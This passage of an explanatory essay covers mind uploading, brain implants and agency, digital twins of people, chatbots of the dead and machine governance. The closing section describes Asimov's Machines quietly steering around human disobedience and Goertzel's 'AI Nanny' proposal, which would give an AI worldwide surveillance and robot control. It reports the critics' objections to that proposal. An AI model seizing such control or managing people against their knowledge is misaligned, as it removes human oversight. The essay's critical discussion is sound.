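| Dying, doubts about identity | 48% | 200 | 5 | 96 | Upload |
| Dying, very doubtful of survival | 5% | 200 | 5 | 10 | Upload |

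A healthy person who doubts that the upload would be them might choose differently if they agree with Parfit. There is a 32 per cent chance that the upload is conscious but someone else. If that outcome is worth 100 instead of nothing, the expected value of uploading rises from 96 to 128, which makes uploading the better choice.

The wager is weakest for people who are dying. Gäb's *Should You Upload Your Mind?* begins with a terminally ill patient who is offered the chance to upload. Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for such a person, who has little to lose. He expects few people to be in that position, because he thinks medicine will probably overcome ageing before anyone learns to upload a mind. Danaher replies that this forecast is irrelevant to someone who has to choose before a cure is available.

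For a dying person, surviving as an upload under someone else's control may be a greater danger than not surviving. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* raises the possibility that an upload would run on a system whose owner didn't care about its interests. This should worry people more if they believe the upload would be them. Suppose the dying person's 48 per cent chance of survival is split equally between a life worth 200 and a captivity worth −200. Uploading then has an expected value of zero, which is less than the value of the few days of ordinary life that remain.

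## Who is acting when a device in the brain helps?

Uploading is hypothetical, but people with brain implants already act through machines, and it isn't always clear how much of an action is theirs. Normally, someone who picks up a cup causes the movement, feels that they caused it, and is responsible for what happens to the cup. Psychologists call the feeling of causing an action the sense of agency.

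Electrical stimulation of the brain can separate the feeling of moving from actual movement. In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. Stimulating the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, made patients want to move, and a stronger current convinced them that they had moved when no muscle had. Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, made patients move, but they denied having done so.

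A person can be responsible for an outcome without feeling in control or being in control. A driver who falls asleep doesn't feel that she is steering, and in the ordinary sense she isn't, but she is to blame for the crash if she knew she was too tired to drive. Implant users may feel in control when they aren't, and a court would need to know more than whether they felt in control or were in control to decide whom to blame.

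### An implant that only gave advice

The Seattle company NeuroVista ran the first trial of an implant that predicted epileptic seizures. Surgeons in Melbourne laid electrodes on the brains of 15 people with drug-resistant epilepsy. Software learned the patterns that came before each person's seizures, and a handheld unit warned of the next one with a light and a beep. The device did nothing else, so the patient decided whether to take a pill, lie down or carry on.

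Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the 15 patients, five in person for about an hour each and one by email. Four felt more confident and more in control of their lives. A fifth ignored the warnings. The sixth said the constant beeping made her feel she had no control over what she was going to do, and she became depressed.

Another account of the trial suggests that a device can have this effect because its predictions are accurate. Hannah Galvin, who took part at 22, told The New Yorker in *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* (2021) that her unit flashed all the time. It was correctly predicting up to a hundred tiny seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known about. She had never accepted that epilepsy was part of her life, and she hated the device because it kept reminding her. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that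 doctors might refuse such implants to people who already struggle to fit their illness into their picture of themselves. One distressed patient in a sample of six is weak evidence for such a policy, but her case is a good reason to prepare people for what they may learn.

Rita Leggett had the opposite experience. The warnings came about 15 minutes ahead, which gave her medication time to work, and her seizures stopped. She told her interviewers that the device "became me". In 2013, about three years after her operation, NeuroVista ran out of money and she learned that the implant had to come out. Her husband asked whether he could do anything to prevent it. But the company would no longer be there to help if the battery ran down, a lead broke or the wound became infected.

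Marcello Ienca, a bioethicist, compared the removal of Leggett's device to taking someone's organ without consent, the Star-Telegram reports. He thinks only medical necessity could justify it. In *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, Cassinadri and Ienca (2024) examine the case under theories that let the mind extend into devices and theories that confine it to the brain. The device largely met the first three of Clark and Chalmers' four conditions, since she carried it everywhere, could read it at a glance and trusted it. It failed the fourth because each warning was new to her. But its removal harmed her whether or not she was right that it was part of her, because she lost an ability she had built her life around.

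Participants in such trials often agree at the start that surgeons will remove the device at the end. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, argue that this consent may lose its authority, because nobody can know beforehand what it is like to live with an implant and depend on it. They want researchers to ask for consent again at intervals, and to treat leaving a study and giving up the device as separate decisions. This seems sensible, but a right to keep an implant is of little use unless somebody has a duty to maintain it.

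After the operation, Leggett could still recognize the odd feeling that comes before a seizure, which she had learned to notice when seizures no longer left her confused. She now takes a pill when she feels it, sometimes after asking her husband, and has no seizures. She told The New Yorker that she would love to have another implant.

### Does stimulation change the person who decides?

Unlike NeuroVista's device, which only recorded brain activity, a deep-brain stimulator alters it, sometimes within moments. Gilbert's *The psychological impacts of implantable brain-computer interfaces on human agency and autonomy* (2025) quotes a 1999 report about a woman with Parkinson's disease who began to cry and said she no longer wished to live while current flowed through one contact on her electrode. Her despair lifted less than 90 seconds after doctors stopped the current, and the other contacts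 had no such effect, so the current almost certainly caused it.

Lasting changes are much harder to explain. The New Yorker describes a French study from 2006 in which 65 per cent of patients saw their marriage or relationship break down within two years of an otherwise successful implant, and 64 per cent wanted to leave their careers. One patient said he felt like RoboCop, under remote control. Drawing on reports like this, ethicists came to write as if everyone knew that stimulation changes personality.

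In 2018 Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen searched more than 1,500 articles and argued that the data did not support the strength of the claim that deep brain stimulation changes personality. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, accept much of the critique. They repeat its finding that only 12.5 per cent of first-hand studies gave significant evidence of such changes, and that the eight studies of the question all lacked a control group. The critics' follow-up, *Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble* (2020), adds that unsupported claims could frighten patients away from a treatment that would help them. Quantitative data were still scarce in 2025. Of the 77 papers covered by *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric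 Disorders*, 65 were reviews or opinion pieces, ten were interview studies and two had quantitative data.

A marriage might fail after the operation because the stimulation changed the patient, or because the couple had built their life around an illness that suddenly became much milder. To tell which, researchers would need a group of patients who recovered just as well without stimulation. Pugh and colleagues doubt that they could recruit one, because stimulation is usually the last resort. They also think the cause hardly matters, since the change is important to the patient either way. That is true for someone deciding whether to have the operation, but the cause matters more to the question of who is acting. A woman who leaves her husband because she is finally well enough to do so has made her own choice, but it is less clear that the choice is hers if the stimulation has made her manic.

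Better studies have begun to appear, and most of them are reassuring about stimulation itself:

- Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024), in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, asked people with Parkinson's disease before surgery which three of their traits they most feared losing. Of the 49 they followed, 23 showed at least one of these traits markedly more six months after surgery, and four showed one markedly less. Carers gave similar ratings. The study had no comparison group.
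- Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, found less welcome changes. Of 17 patients with stimulators, 12 said they had become less outgoing, and 14 of their relatives thought they had become more emotionally unstable. But most of the 15 patients who received a drug through a pump instead also reported changes for the worse. Everyone was comparing the present with a remembered past, in some cases years later.
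- *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function* (2025) found no significant difference in personality between patients with stimulators and patients who took only drugs, though both groups differed from healthy people.

Parkinson's disease and its drugs therefore probably explain more of the typical change than the stimulation does. Some people may still change a lot, and others may notice before they do. According to *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation* (2023), patients and carers rated the patients' personality similarly before surgery, but afterwards families saw more apathy and disinhibition than the patients saw in themselves.

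In depression, the treatment is meant to change the patient's mood. *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* (2023) reports interviews with six patients and five carers, held before the operation and again nine months after stimulation began. The patients who benefited felt reconnected with the person they had been before the illness, though still far from the person they wanted to be.

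A stimulator also affects the decision to keep using it. Drugs wear off, so patients regularly find out what they are like without them, but stimulation is often continuous, so patients usually decide whether to continue while stimulated. Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues (2023) recall a Dutch patient who was manic and reckless with his stimulator on, and disabled and depressed with it off. His doctors switched it off and asked him to choose. He chose stimulation, which meant living in a psychiatric hospital. It is hard to think of a fairer procedure, but he was still depressed when he made a choice that he would live with while manic.

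Some newer stimulators adjust automatically from moment to moment. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* describes a woman with depression whose implant reads her brain activity and delivers current only when it crosses a threshold. *Staying in the Loop* warns that such devices may remove the person from the loop of control in areas of life where conscious control seems central to agency. The woman chose this arrangement, as people choose a thermostat's setting, but unlike a thermostat, her implant can affect whether she still likes what she chose.

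### When software finishes the movement

Because movement decoders are imprecise, engineers often let software help control the movement, an arrangement called shared control. The software uses the start of a movement, and sometimes a camera, to estimate which object the person is aiming for. It then combines its own commands with the decoded ones, and may take over more of the movement as the hand nears the object.

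The benefits can be large. In 2025 Johannes Lee and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested AI "copilots" with a cap that reads brain signals through the scalp. With a copilot, a participant with paralysis hit targets with a cursor at 3.9 times the rate achieved without it. With a second copilot, the same participant used a robotic arm to move blocks around a table, which they could not do without it. Someone who can move blocks only with help has more agency than someone who can't move them at all, so the software's share of the steering is a poor reason to object to the help.

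The person may not be able to tell how much the device did. In 2012 David Coyle and colleagues had healthy people point at targets with a cursor that the computer nudged in the right direction. Their sense of agency persisted with mild assistance but fell when the help became stronger. In 2015 Wen Wen and colleagues found that help could even increase the sense of agency. Their participants steered a dot with keys and felt more in control when the computer ignored their wrong key presses, even though it was then carrying out fewer of their commands.

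The same thing happens with brain signals. Also in 2015, Nathan Evans and colleagues let people move a cursor by imagining movements, and sometimes showed them a different movement from the one the decoder had read. This usually weakened their sense of agency. But when the false feedback corrected a poor attempt, people could feel strongly that they had moved the cursor themselves, and a bigger correction could make the feeling stronger. People seem to judge whether they acted largely by whether they got the result they wanted, so a good copilot will be hard to notice.

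False feedback can also do practical harm. In 2022 Andrea Serino and colleagues worked with a paralysed man whose implant moved his hand by stimulating his arm muscles. When they made the hand's movement conflict with his command, he felt less that he had caused the movement, and signals linked to this feeling affected how well the implant worked. In 2025 Jean-Paul Noel and colleagues used a similar set-up and found that a paralysed participant perceived the intention to move and the movement as closer together in time than they were. Psychologists have long used a similar compression, between an action and its effect, as a sign of voluntary action, so in this respect the restored movement resembled an ordinary one.

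But an implant can also act before its user consciously tries to. Nature reported in November 2025 on Nancy Smith, who was paralysed in a car crash and played simple tunes on a virtual piano by imagining the key presses. To her, the keys seemed to be hitting themselves. Richard Andersen, who led the trial at the California Institute of Technology, said the system detected her intention hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried to play. The notes were the ones she wanted and her own brain had produced the signals, so in one sense she caused the notes. But she didn't feel that she had, and she might have had no time to change her mind.

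Mistakes are more unsettling. Gilbert reports on a quadriplegic participant whose implant sometimes triggered a movement without an explicit command. The participant would then wonder, "Did I think that?", and whether the fault was theirs or the computer's. Zhao and Lin draw on interviews with nine users of brain-computer interfaces, who tended to blame themselves when the system went wrong. Some of that blame must be misplaced, since decoders also make errors.

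Suppose a shared-control arm spills hot tea on a visitor. The user meant to pick up the cup, and may feel that they spilled it. But if the software misjudged the cup's position, only its maker could have prevented the accident, so the maker should answer for it. That changes if the user knew that the arm often failed with cups and went ahead anyway, as the tired driver did. Responsibility depends much more on what each party could foresee and prevent than on anyone's sense of agency. The usual mistake is to blame a person for the actions of an automated system that they barely controlled. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone".

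### Whose words are they?

Speech is the hardest case, because people treat words as evidence of what someone thinks. Brad Smith, who has ALS and cannot speak, was the third person to receive Neuralink's implant. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that he had used Musk's AI model Grok to draft replies. When a friend wanted a present for a girlfriend who loves horses, Smith picked Grok's joking suggestion of a bouquet of carrots, and the friend heard it in a synthetic copy of Smith's old voice.

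Whether the user of a brain device is the author of a reply depends less on how much information they supplied than on whether they understood the words, meant them, and could easily have said something else. At about five bits a word, a 15-word reply carries about 75 bits. A user who chooses one of four drafts supplies two of those bits, and the model supplies the rest. But someone who answers "yes" to a marriage proposal supplies only one bit and is entirely responsible for the answer.

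On the last condition, an implant differs from a phone that suggests replies. A healthy person who dislikes all four drafts can type a fifth in seconds. Someone who selects letters one at a time may accept a draft that is nearly right, because writing a better one would take minutes, and by then the conversation would have moved on. Over a year, a person could get a reputation for jokes, warmth or opinions that came mostly from the software. This is a good reason to want faster decoders, and a better one than keeping up with AI. The man in Card's study can already communicate fast enough to use his own words, although a language model still helps determine which words he meant.

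Accepting a draft can also change what the user believes. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an AI assistant that favoured one side. The people who had the assistant leaned towards its view, both in their writing and in a survey afterwards. None of them had an implant, and all could easily have ignored the suggestions.

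Because people often decide first and find reasons later, Lyreskog and colleagues suggest treating a choice as a person's own if that person can explain it in terms of what they want. But they also worry that an AI could learn which explanations its user finds convincing, then supply both the choice and the reasons. The user would pass the test every time, and nobody could tell whether they would have chosen differently without the AI. No existing implant does this, though a system that drafts replies in someone's style already learns some of what such an AI would need.

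### Vetoes, visible suggestions and records

In 2017 Jens Clausen and colleagues proposed in *Science* that any partly autonomous brain-controlled device should have a veto, so that its user can stop what it has begun. A 2016 experiment by Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues showed how late people can cancel their own movements. A computer tried to predict from scalp recordings when participants were about to press a pedal, and showed them a stop signal. They could still hold back if the signal came more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement began.

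A device that acts on the earliest brain signals would remove the user's chance to veto an action unless it waited. A half-second delay would be acceptable before sending a message or closing a robotic hand, but it would make a cursor almost unusable. Vetoes therefore suit single, consequential actions better than continuous ones. The keyword lock that Kunz and colleagues tested instead does nothing until the user gives permission, and it worked reliably for the one participant who tried it live. Neither method helps when users wrongly believe an action is their own, since people rarely veto a result they like.

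Showing people what the software has suggested may not solve this problem. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed up the study of biased writing assistants with two larger experiments, and found that telling people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, did not stop their attitudes from shifting. Labels may still help the listener. A label would have told Smith's friend whether the carrots were Smith's idea or the software's.

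The other proposal is to record what the device contributed, by storing the decoded command separately from the software's correction, or the drafts on offer along with the one the user chose. Engineers could easily build this, because a shared-control system already has to compute both the command and the correction. After the accident with the tea, the record would show whether the arm had followed the user's command or the software's correction. The participant who kept asking "Did I think that?" could also use it to check whether the decoder had picked up a weak signal or none. No trial seems to have tested whether such a record makes users blame themselves less or helps courts judge them better. Because it would contain detailed neural data, including signs of things the user nearly did, the user would need a say in who could read it.

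## Can a machine imitate a person well enough to stand in for them?

Software needs only enough of a person's past words, not an implant, to draft replies in their style. It could go on writing after the person died. Some transhumanists think that recording people this way could one day preserve them.

The sociologist Bainbridge (2006) described two approaches to "personality capture", recording a personality so that a computer can later imitate it. Scientists could map the connections between a brain's neurons, which he expected to take several decades, or they could record what a person says and does. Computers were already better at storing a personality than at acting it out. He thought this was very good news, because people who were likely to die soon could store their personalities now and be re-animated later. In *Whole-Personality Emulation*, Bainbridge (2012) reported collecting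 questionnaire answers from 3,267 Americans as raw material for AI agents that would match their personalities.

In *Human Rights for Cyberconscious Beings*, the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt (2015) defines a "mindclone" as a software version of a mind, made from the thoughts, memories, beliefs and values that its owner has put into it. According to *Digital Immortality*, her Terasem movement expects future software, called "mindware", to turn a detailed enough digital record of a person, called a "mindfile", into a conscious counterpart of that person. In *Virtually Human*, Rothblatt gives an early example, a talking robot called Bina48 that draws on records of her wife.

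Ray Kurzweil has tried something simpler with the papers of his father Fredric, who died in 1970. *Chatbots of the dead*, by Amy Kurzweil and Daniel Story, describes the result, Fredbot, which Amy helped her father Ray build. It answered each question with a sentence Fredric had written. In an interview published by KPBS (2023), Ray said the answers resembled what he remembered his father would have said. The resemblance is less impressive than it sounds, because the sentences were all Fredric's own.

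Predicting a person, sounding like them and being them are different things. A wife may know how her husband will vote without being able to imitate him, and an impressionist can sound like a politician without knowing how that politician would vote. Researchers have tested how well software predicts people and how well it sounds like them, but nobody has a test for whether software is the person it imitates.

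### Predicting a person's answers

A digital twin of a person is a model that uses data about them to predict what they would say or choose. The best-known examples come from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers then put each person's whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person would.

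The researchers tested the agents on 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The agents picked the person's own answer 68.85 per cent of the time, while random guessing would have been right 27 per cent of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own earlier answers only 81.25 per cent of the time. Dividing 68.85 by 81.25 gives the headline result of 85 per cent.

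The adjustment is fair, because nobody can expect a model to predict answers that people change within a fortnight. But agents given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71 per cent on the same measure. Those four facts were therefore enough for most of the score, and the interview added 14 points.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave twins a harder test. They used a group of people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences, and invited them to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, received each person's earlier answers and predicted the new ones. The researchers scored accuracy as follows:

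accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the twin's answer and the person's ÷ length of the scale)

They also calculated a correlation for each outcome to see whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same. A correlation of 1 would mean the twins' answers rose and fell perfectly in line with people's, and 0 would mean there was no relationship.

| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
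|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

By this measure of accuracy, 500 answers helped the twins hardly more than 14 facts did. The answers did improve the correlation, but only to about the level of that between height and intelligence. Peng and colleagues explain how the two measures can differ, using the example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins that know only demographics might say 3 for both. Better-informed twins might say 3 and 5, which puts the people in the right order but is still off by one point each time.

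Park's team had reported much higher correlations, partly because they calculated each one across all the questions one person answered. A model can do well on that measure just by giving high numbers on the questions where most people do.

### Why a twin can match the group and miss the person

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separate what a model knows about people in general from what it knows about one person. They split every answer into two parts:

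answer = the average answer to that question + the person's deviation from the average

Some of the deviation is noise that changes from one occasion to the next. Some is a general tendency, such as giving high ratings to everything. The rest depends on the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander.

Ahn and colleagues measured these parts using data from people who had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. Noise made up 39 per cent of the variation in the deviations, general tendencies 6 per cent, and particular tastes and opinions 55 per cent. The twins captured only about a tenth of this last part, while people's own earlier answers captured 58 per cent. In all four datasets they examined, a rule that gave everyone the average answer was more accurate than the language model.

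Such a model can still look excellent to a researcher who compares averages. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that shuffling the twins' answers among people would not change the average. They report an experiment on framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same options appear as gains or as losses. Framing shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94, so the twins correctly reflected that framing matters. But within each version of the question, the correlation between people's answers and their own twins' was 0.003, which means the twins gave almost no clue to how any individual would answer.

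Later results are more favourable to twins. Park's team revised its paper, using the newer model Claude Opus 5.5 and combining the interviews with survey answers. These twins agreed with their own person 73 per cent of the time and with a generic simulation, the model's idea of an average person, 64 per cent of the time. Twins given only demographic facts agreed with their own person 61 per cent of the time and with the generic simulation 75 per cent of the time, so the richer data made the twins more like the individual than like the average. But in games where people divided or invested real money, none of the prompted twins predicted choices better than the group average did.

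*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports a correlation of up to 0.59 for twins of 500 people in a German household survey, much stronger than Peng's team found. The test questions came from the same survey as the twins' information, which probably helped. Likewise, participants in Park's study had directly answered about a tenth of the survey questions in their interviews, and another four-tenths of the answers could be inferred from what they said. A twin can therefore be good at predicting how its owner would answer questions similar to ones they have already answered, but people are more likely to need a stand-in for situations they have never discussed.

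A lack of data only partly explains the limit. Ahn's team trained a simple statistical model on other people's answers to each question. In two datasets, that model explained two to three times as much of the deviations as the language model did using the same records. Better software could probably narrow the gap.

### Sounding like someone to their friends

*Identity from the Outside* (2026) distinguishes between matching a person's questionnaire answers and passing as that person in conversation with people who know them. In *Who are you?* (2026), Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues tested the second using a variant of the Turing test. One player chats by text with a friend and with an impostor pretending to be that friend, then guesses which is which.

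They first used only human players, in ten groups of three people who knew one another. The guessers were right in 17 of 30 rounds, which could easily have been luck. Those who guessed wrong were still 72 per cent confident on average.

The team then built software to imitate the paper's lead author and gave it 434,085 messages from his conversations, a personality test, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Before each reply, the software retrieved 50 relevant passages from the archive and passed them to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now an old model. His friends and colleagues chose the software over a human impostor in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose the real author over the software in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance.

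The game's rules made impersonation easier. Players had to discuss topics such as rescuing an elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and they couldn't ask personal questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" People also failed to recognise their friends reliably when another human was the impostor, so a draw is weak evidence about the software. A modern model might do better, but the test would need more rounds and harder questions to show it.

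In the *Individual Turing Test* (Wellyanto and colleagues, 2026), acquaintances of a volunteer judged replies that software had written from ten years of the volunteer's messages. The software was far better at fooling strangers than at fooling acquaintances. Training a model on the messages best captured the volunteer's everyday style, while looking up old messages worked better for reproducing the volunteer's opinions.

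### Talking to the dead

A chatbot of a dead person lets the bereaved explore what that person left behind. Amy Kurzweil never met her grandfather, but Fredbot, a chatbot based on him, let her have a kind of conversation with him. Other builders want their chatbots to write new sentences. The first version of Eugenia Kuyda's chatbot of her friend Roman Mazurenko, who died in a traffic accident, replied only with his own messages, but later versions composed replies in his voice.

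Critics fear that mourners will treat the chatbot as the person, or depend on something that can't love them back. A company that earns money from each conversation would have a reason to encourage this. Kurzweil and Story answer that these objections assume a chatbot should replace the dead. They compare it instead to an actor in a play that the audience joins in. Nobody thinks an actor's portrayal of a historical figure is the only true one, and a family could build several chatbots from the same grandfather's letters, each showing a different side of him.

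This is a good defence of Fredbot, whose builders knew what it was, but a weaker one for a commercial product that composes new sentences. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a man that his late father forgave him. The man may know he is talking to software and still take its answer as evidence about his father.

Consent is difficult too. Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska argued in 2024 that companies should get consent both from the people whose data they use and from those who will talk to the resulting imitation. That still leaves out everyone who wrote to the deceased. In the imitation game, the lead author had exchanged messages with 2,949 people and written only 39 per cent of the messages in his archive.

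There is little evidence about how these chatbots affect grief. In 2023 Anna Xygkou and colleagues interviewed ten mourners who used chatbots, some as a simulation of the dead and others as a listener or friend. Such interviews can help explain why people value a chatbot, but this group was too small and self-selected to establish whether chatbots help or harm mourners in general.

### Predicting what a patient would want

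When a patient is unconscious, doctors usually ask relatives what the patient would choose, but relatives often don't know. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 studies and found that the people who would decide for a patient predicted the patient's wishes correctly 68 per cent of the time. Many relatives also find the responsibility distressing.

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014 that software could use statistics about similar people to predict which treatment an incapacitated patient would want. Critics replied that it might be accurate and still ignore the patient's own values and reasons. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues suggested personalising the software by training a language model on material from the patient's own life, such as past treatment decisions. They argued that this could be more accurate and would reflect the patient's own reasons.

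However, training a model on personal material doesn't guarantee a personal prediction. In the study by Peng's team, the twins given 500 answers resembled the twins given only demographic facts much more than they resembled the people themselves. A hospital could buy a personalised predictor and get something close to the statistical one that the critics rejected. The revised results from Park's team show that this isn't inevitable, but the hospital would need to check whether its predictor had the same problem.

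Average accuracy would be a poor test. Suppose that 80 per cent of people with a certain condition would refuse a ventilator. A model that predicts refusal for everyone is right 80 per cent of the time, more often than the relatives' 68 per cent, but it is wrong about every patient who would want the ventilator. A useful trial would ask healthy volunteers which treatments they would want, have both their relatives and the model predict the answers, and report the errors separately for people with unusual wishes.

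Patients could consent in advance to the use of their private messages, and could test the model while they were well by comparing its answers with their own. But they might change their minds once they had lived with an illness, and the model would reflect only their earlier views. No published trial seems to have used a personalised model to guide a real patient's care. Until one has, such a model is at most something for relatives to consider alongside their own memories of the patient.

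### Letting an agent vote

César Hidalgo, a physicist who studies how societies learn, suggested in a 2018 talk that every citizen could have a software agent to vote on their behalf. Few people have time to read every bill, and voters who choose a politician have to accept all of that politician's positions. An agent given its owner's views could vote on each bill separately.

Hidalgo later tested part of the idea with Jairo Gudiño and Umberto Grandi, without having any agent cast a real vote. They asked Brazilians to choose between policies from the programmes of the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election, then trained language models to predict choices the models had not seen. An early version of their paper reported accuracy of 69 to 76 per cent. The models did better than a rule that people always prefer their own candidate's policies, so their predictions reflected more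 than party loyalty.

Whether 75 per cent is good enough depends on the kind of mistakes. Suppose 55 per cent of citizens support a bill and every agent has a 75 per cent chance of voting as its owner would. The share of agents voting for the bill is:

0.55 × 0.75 + 0.45 × 0.25 = 52.5 per cent

The bill still passes, because mistakes on the two sides partly cancel out. But if supporters' agents are right 70 per cent of the time and opponents' agents 80 per cent, the share in favour falls to 47.5 per cent and the bill fails, even though overall accuracy hardly changes.

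Systematic mistakes are a realistic risk. Peng's team found that digital twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate views. The twins were also more willing than the people they imitated to pay taxes for universal health care, and less concerned about algorithms in hiring.

If the agents' mistakes did cancel out, the total would be right even though many agents had voted against their owners' wishes. But a government that only wants the right total could run a good opinion poll. A personal agent is attractive because it represents one citizen, and the evidence on how well it does so is mixed. Peng's twins had weaker correlations on political questions, while Ahn's team found that twins were best at predicting which policies a person supports.

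Citizens could check each vote before the agent cast it, but anyone with time to do that properly would have little need for an agent. Those who never check have agreed to let the agent vote for them but not to any particular vote, and they miss the chance to be persuaded by the debate.

### Would a perfect likeness be the person?

Even if a person is a pattern, as patternists like Kurzweil believe, a digital twin that passes tests of likeness may not be its owner. Those tests measure what the twin says, and very different processes can produce the same words. Fredbot produced Fredric's exact words by looking them up, which is nothing like how he wrote them.

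The records also contain very little of the pattern. At about five bits a word, one of Park's two-hour interviews comes to some 32,000 bits, or four kilobytes. Countless possible people, with different memories and private thoughts, could have given the same interview. Software has to guess the rest, and its guesses tend towards what most people would say. *Digital Immortality* relies on a future superintelligence to reconstruct the person as accurately as possible. A superintelligence could infer more from the same records, but it couldn't recover a memory that had left no trace in them.

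Rothblatt predicts that when a person's body dies, her mindclone will not feel that it has died, and will miss the body as an amputee misses a limb. A program imitating someone who expected to survive would report this whether or not she had survived. If the mindclone was running while she was alive, the two existed at the same time, which raises the problem of duplicates that patternism already faces.

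In "Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension" (2025), Iglesias, Earp and colleagues argue that a digital twin could provide some of what people want from a longer life, such as progress on their projects, even though it may not literally extend their lives on the leading theories of identity. It might also continue part of a person's role in other people's lives, and some philosophers consider that role part of being a person.

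A twin could plausibly fulfil some of a person's hopes for others. A mother who wants her children to have her advice could get some of what she wants if the twin gives the advice she would have given. If she wants to see them grow up, a twin is no use to her unless it is conscious and is also her.

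## Would machines manage human affairs better than people do?

The case for letting machines manage human affairs starts from the claim that they would make better decisions than the officials or managers they replaced. A machine could do this without resembling a person. Even if it did make better decisions, people might still have good reasons to refuse its rule.

### Three early versions

In December 1948 Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and philosopher, reviewed Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* for Le Monde. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints the article. Computers then filled rooms and calculated the paths of shells. Dubarle imagined one that would collect information on production and markets, allow for how people usually react, and predict the most likely results of each measure a government could take. He suggested that it might make up for the obvious failings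 of politicians.

He had two reasons for thinking this possible. Anti-aircraft devices already estimated where a pilot who knew he was under fire would fly next, so a machine could predict how people would probably behave. Engineers could also conceive of a machine that played decent chess, which showed that machines could choose good moves against an opponent. Dubarle compared governing to a game with many players and incomplete rules. With the machine's help, the state would become the shrewdest player, and everyone else would have to cooperate with the state's plan or face ruin.

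But Dubarle doubted that the forecasts would hold, because people change the rules of this game as they react to it. Gallup's polls had just failed to foresee Harry Truman's victory in the US presidential election. Dubarle thought that forecasts would be stable only if most people didn't understand what was happening, or if they willingly left the decisions to a few leaders. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, calls Dubarle's article a dystopia from the birth of computing. Wiener replied that he was more afraid of the people who would use such machines than of the machines.

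In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), Isaac Asimov gave his Machines a way around Dubarle's problem. The head of the world government notices small failures, such as a steel surplus and a delayed canal, and suspects that opponents of the Machines are ignoring their instructions. Susan Calvin, the story's expert on robots, explains that the Machines predict this disobedience and allow for it in their next instructions. She adds that people never controlled the economy, because they were always at the mercy of forces they didn't understand. The story assumes that the Machines know what is good for humanity.

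The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made the most detailed proposal in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). His "AI Nanny" would prevent anyone from building a vastly superhuman AI, either for ever or until people understood how to do it well. Goertzel wanted it to have:

- intelligence somewhat above the human level, but not far above it
- access to a worldwide surveillance network
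- control of the world's robots, including those in factories
- explicit goals, and a strong inhibition against changing them
- a strong inhibition against rapidly increasing its own intelligence
- a duty to help end disease, involuntary death and scarcity
- a duty to stop any technology that would prevent it from doing its job
- a strong inhibition against doing anything that most people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand
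- openness to thoughtful people who tell it that it has misread its goals
- a duty to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

In an earlier essay, Goertzel concluded that such a system was probably feasible. According to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making it safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a superintelligence safe. Their objection looks right for most of the list. Engineers would have to specify goals that remained acceptable for two centuries, and limiting the system's intelligence wouldn't help if the goals were wrong, since it would already control the robots. Two of the conditions also conflict, because a system that listens when people say it has misread its goals can correct its mistakes, but clever people might persuade it to make new ones.

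These proposals rest on four claims about machines:

1. They treat similar cases alike, while people are inconsistent.
2. They can take more information into account.
3. They have no private interests.
4. They can coordinate far more people than any human manager could.

### Are machines more consistent?

The evidence for this claim is strong and goes back to the 1950s, when psychologists began comparing experts' predictions, such as whether a patient will recover, with those made by simple statistical formulas from recorded facts. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such comparisons from medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They did clearly better in 63 studies and clearly worse in eight, and the other 65 were close to ties. How much experience the experts had made little difference.

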